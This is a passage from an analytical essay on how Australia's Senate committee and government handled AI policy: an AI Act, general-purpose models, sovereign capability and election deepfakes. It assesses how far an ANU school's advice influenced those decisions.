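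In what it described as a loose version of Ashby's principle, the school said that the people who design a system should be at least as diverse as the system they want to change. This goes beyond Ashby, because a team with varied backgrounds may still have only one possible response. Ashby's own version concerns the range of responses, so it applies more directly to regulation. However diverse its staff, an agency that could only fine companies after the event could do little for a customer whom a chatbot had wrongly turned away from a hardship plan. It would also need powers to demand records, order a correction or suspend the service.

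## Where the advice differed from others', and what government did

The school's teaching about systems did not settle whether Australia should pass an AI Act, which models the Act should cover, or whether the government should fund an Australian model. Other witnesses gave the Senate's Select Committee direct answers. Bell had taken a position on some of these questions as a member of an expert panel, but readers mostly have to infer the school's view from how it described AI.

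### A new law or the existing ones

Lorraine Finlay, Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, told the committee that Parliament should adapt existing laws and write new ones only for the gaps, because discrimination law already applies to new technology and its general principles don't change. Several industry groups agreed. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, published a paper on regulating AI in early 2024. According to the Australian Institute of Company Directors, the commission advised against rules stricter than those overseas or inconsistent with them, so that Australia would stay competitive.

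Bell's clearest recorded position is on the same side. She was a member of the 2019 ACOLA panel, which wanted governments to apply existing law first. But the panel wrote before ChatGPT was released, and she may have answered differently in 2024.

The government replied to this argument in its September 2024 proposals paper, which the Parliament of Australia summarises. Many laws assume that a person acts or decides, so it is unclear who is responsible when an AI system does. Someone harmed by a system may also need to know how it works to prove their case, so their right to compensation may be of little use if the developer won't explain the system.

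The committee's majority recommended the third of the government's three options, a dedicated AI Act for high-risk uses across the economy. It rejected the first, which was to write the guardrails into existing laws sector by sector, because it thought this would produce inconsistent rules and require Parliament to keep updating many statutes as the technology changed. The majority conceded that a single Act might duplicate existing law, and asked the government to keep the overlap small.

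Both sides appealed to consistency with other countries. The majority thought a single Act would fit the existing or intended approaches of the European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. But those approaches could also have supported waiting, because only the EU had a comprehensive law in force. Canada's bill was still before its House of Commons, the UK government had only announced that it would introduce one, and the US president had issued an executive order that relied mainly on guidelines.

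In their *Dissenting report*, the committee's Coalition members, Senators McGrath and Reynolds, called an AI Act a last resort, for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill. They expected an Act to hold back productivity when growth was already close to zero. Their position was similar to the 2019 panel's, but they were more worried about the cost to business.

### Uses, models or whole systems

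The government attached duties to uses because the same system can be nearly harmless in one sector and dangerous in another. Critics in the 2023 consultation replied that nobody can reliably predict the risks of a model designed for general use, and that companies may underestimate risk when they assess themselves.

The committee's majority wanted the law to combine a principles-based definition of high-risk uses with a list of examples that included general-purpose models. One of its main reasons was developers' secrecy. Researchers at Stanford University rate developers' openness on 100 indicators, and in May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. When the senators gave Google a list of 28 of its products and asked which had supplied user data for training, the company answered only that it trained on publicly available data.

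Some developers objected that compliance would be a burden. The majority answered that a firm with the resources to build such a model could afford to test and explain it. That is a good answer for a company like Google, but the recommendation would also cover a university that trained a small language model. McGrath and Reynolds thought the list unnecessary because robust principles would already cover any dangerous model.

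The school's account of AI suggests another approach, with separate duties for whoever controls each layer of the stack, but the school did not turn this into a legal proposal in its advice on education or skills. The Kingston AI Group, chaired by the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel, had a more concrete plan for a national audit body that would hold companies to their claims about their products. The group compared this to food safety and thought it more realistic than trying to regulate an industry based largely overseas.

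The majority in the Australian Senate's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers* came closest to the school's way of thinking when it discussed work. The government had suggested that software for filling in payroll from attendance records was unlikely to be high-risk. The majority objected that a payroll mistake can threaten a worker's economic security, and that workers have less information and bargaining power than their employers. The risk comes partly from the relationship between workers and employers, which someone testing only the software would miss. The majority therefore wanted the definition of high risk to include any use that affects people's rights at work. McGrath and Reynolds opposed this as red tape.

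### An Australian model

The 2023 report had warned that a few mostly American companies controlled the strongest models. Van den Hengel concluded that Australia should build its own. He told the committee that the main benefit would be the infrastructure this work created for an AI industry, and that the model itself would be secondary. Without such an industry, he expected foreign-owned AI to disrupt industries such as mining and agriculture and send more of their profits overseas.

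Cost was the main obstacle. The Australian Senate's *Developing the AI industry in Australia* gives estimates from CSIRO, based on a price of about A$450,000 for a server with eight specialised chips. Training a model like those behind ChatGPT might take 1,250 servers, which would cost $563 million, or close to $1 billion with other expenses. Adapting an existing model would take about 50 servers and cost $100 million in total. Servers would account for less than a quarter of that $100 million, so cheaper chips alone would not make even this option cheap.

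The Productivity Commission argued that Australia has no comparative advantage in general-purpose models, which need enormous amounts of data and money. It preferred smaller specialised models and applications built on other countries' models. Nicholas Davis, a professor of emerging technology, saw benefits in a local model, including better security and better handling of Australian law and language, but advised the government against a "moonshot-style effort". Even van den Hengel wanted public money to support private developers rather than a government-built model.

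The majority sided with the Productivity Commission by name. The majority recommended more support for "sovereign AI capability" (Australia's ability to meet its own AI needs), with a focus on existing strengths and First Nations perspectives. McGrath and Reynolds also supported building this capability.

The 2023 panel's warning is compatible with either policy. CSIRO suggested a way to act on it without building a model, by keeping enough skills and alternative suppliers to cope if a foreign model becomes too expensive or its owner withdraws it.

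### Why the committee did not propose an immediate deepfake ban

By October 2024, with a federal election months away, the Australian Senate committee had to decide whether to recommend a ban like South Korea's. In *Impacts of AI on democracy*, part of its interim report, the majority accepted that a ban could work but doubted that Parliament had time to design one properly. A ban would have to allow satire and comply with the freedom of political communication that the courts have found implied in Australia's constitution.

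Someone would also have to enforce it. Tom Rogers, the Electoral Commissioner, did not want the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) to rule on the truth of political claims, and saw "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality" if it had to. He distinguished such claims from false material about how, when or where to vote.

The majority instead recommended voluntary codes on watermarking AI-generated content so that people or software can identify it. It also asked for a review of mandatory codes and bans, with legislation to follow before the election after the next one. The recommendation was weaker than the majority's reasoning, because the majority doubted that voluntary codes would ultimately be enough.

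*Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* called for an immediate ban on generative AI in election material. Pocock argued that Australia had held 47 federal elections without the technology and could hold one more while Parliament worked out the rules. The Australian Greens also regretted the lack of urgent measures.

In November the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence noted that AI appeared to have had little effect on the US election. McGrath and Reynolds took this as a sign that the danger to Australia was not imminent. They also warned that a broad definition of AI would cover predictive text and routine photo editing, so campaigns would put an AI label on everything. The majority kept its recommendations, and the committee added that social media companies should be accountable for what they publish.

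### Where the reports cite Bell and the school

The committee's two reports cite Bell, the school or its staff at least five times.

| Report | Person or body cited | Point supported | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | Bell | What "AI tech stack" means | Definition |
| Interim | Andrew Meares | How South Korea's ban worked, and the 388 violations detected | Fact |
| Interim | The school | Social media speeds up the spread of false information during elections | Fact |
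| Interim | Bell | AI-generated content should carry watermarks | Led to a recommendation |
| Interim | Bell | Better digital literacy would help people judge AI-generated content | Led to a recommendation |

The AEC also supplied the South Korean figure, so the committee would have had it without Meares. The school's passage on social media describes a problem but proposes no remedy. Next to that passage, the Australian Senate quotes Toby Walsh, Bell's co-author on the 2019 report, who wanted the platforms to be "a bit more accountable".

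The committee named Bell as one of five examples of people and organisations that supported a watermarking requirement. It recommended a voluntary measure, so even here it did not fully adopt the position it attributed to her.

The recommendation on literacy is closer to the school's interests. The committee asked the government to consider ways to improve AI literacy, including among parliamentarians and government agencies, and the school had been teaching both. But the committee cited Bell as one of four sources for the general point, and Rogers gave it more evidence. He reported that the AEC's campaign to get voters to check their sources cost two cents per elector and reached about a fifth of the community.

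The committee cites neither Bell nor the school in its chapters on regulating AI and developing the industry, which contain its recommendations on the AI Act, general-purpose models and support for sovereign capability. Those chapters do cite other ANU bodies. The Tech Policy Design Centre supplied evidence on foreign regulation, and the Integrated Artificial Intelligence Network proposed codes of conduct, accreditation and insurance for AI services.

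### The government's answer in 2026

The Australian Government (2026) replied to the committee on 1 April 2026 by theme, without accepting or rejecting each recommendation. On regulation, it wrote that established laws would remain "the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks. These include privacy, consumer, online safety, workplace and anti-discrimination law. The government did not mention an AI Act or the ten mandatory guardrails, which still had no legal force. It also did not say whether it would treat general-purpose models as high-risk.

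This is less than the sector-by-sector option the committee had rejected, which would at least have made the guardrails binding. The government promised to keep reviewing existing laws and change them as problems arose.

The government did fund a new Australian AI Safety Institute, with $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The institute's job is to test the most capable models and advise ministers and regulators, but it is not a regulator, so someone else must have the legal authority to act if it warns that a model is dangerous. Good Ancestors Policy, which had pressed the committee on catastrophic risk, was among the groups that wanted such a body. It pointed out that Australia had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and committed Australia to developing ways to evaluate these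 models.

The government took much the same approach to sovereign capability as the committee and the Productivity Commission. It emphasised specialised uses of AI in health care, agriculture and manufacturing, and announced a funding round for partnerships between researchers and businesses. It did not commit to building a general-purpose model.

Some binding rules have changed. In August 2024 Parliament clarified that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent covers images made with AI. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. An electricity company that uses a chatbot alone to decide who gets a payment plan would probably have to disclose this. The government has also promised a digital duty of care for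 technology companies and a legal framework for automated decisions in public services.

The government cited a Jobs and Skills Australia estimate that only 4% of workers are in occupations highly exposed to automation. The agency based its analysis on GPT-4, a model released in 2023, so the estimate is weak evidence of how soon workers will need protection.

The government did not ban election deepfakes either. In 2024 it introduced a bill to require labels on digitally altered election material. By April 2026 it was waiting for a parliamentary inquiry into the 2025 election before considering further changes. A government taskforce found that AI did not interfere with the running of that election and was unlikely to have affected trust in the result.

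### Three grades of influence

There is clear evidence that the advice was cited, but citation is the weakest kind of influence. The best example is the definition of the tech stack, which changed the vocabulary of the final report, though none of the committee's recommendations depends on it.

The committee agreed with Bell on literacy and partly agreed with her on watermarks, as it did with several other witnesses. The government's decision to rely on existing law also matches the 2019 panel's advice, but the government did not credit the panel, and industry groups and the Coalition had urged much the same approach more recently. On the question of an Australian model, the Productivity Commission has a stronger claim to influence, because the committee said it agreed with the commission's conclusions.

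Evidence that advice changed a decision should include some sign that the decision would otherwise have been different. In these reports, the evidence about Rogers's advice comes closest. Some witnesses wanted the AEC to regulate AI-generated political content, but the committee declined to recommend it, giving particular attention to his objection. Neither the committee nor the government's 2026 response gives a comparable account of Bell's or the school's advice. Bell's council meetings or the school's briefings could have changed a decision, but establishing that would require drafts, minutes or an account from someone involved.
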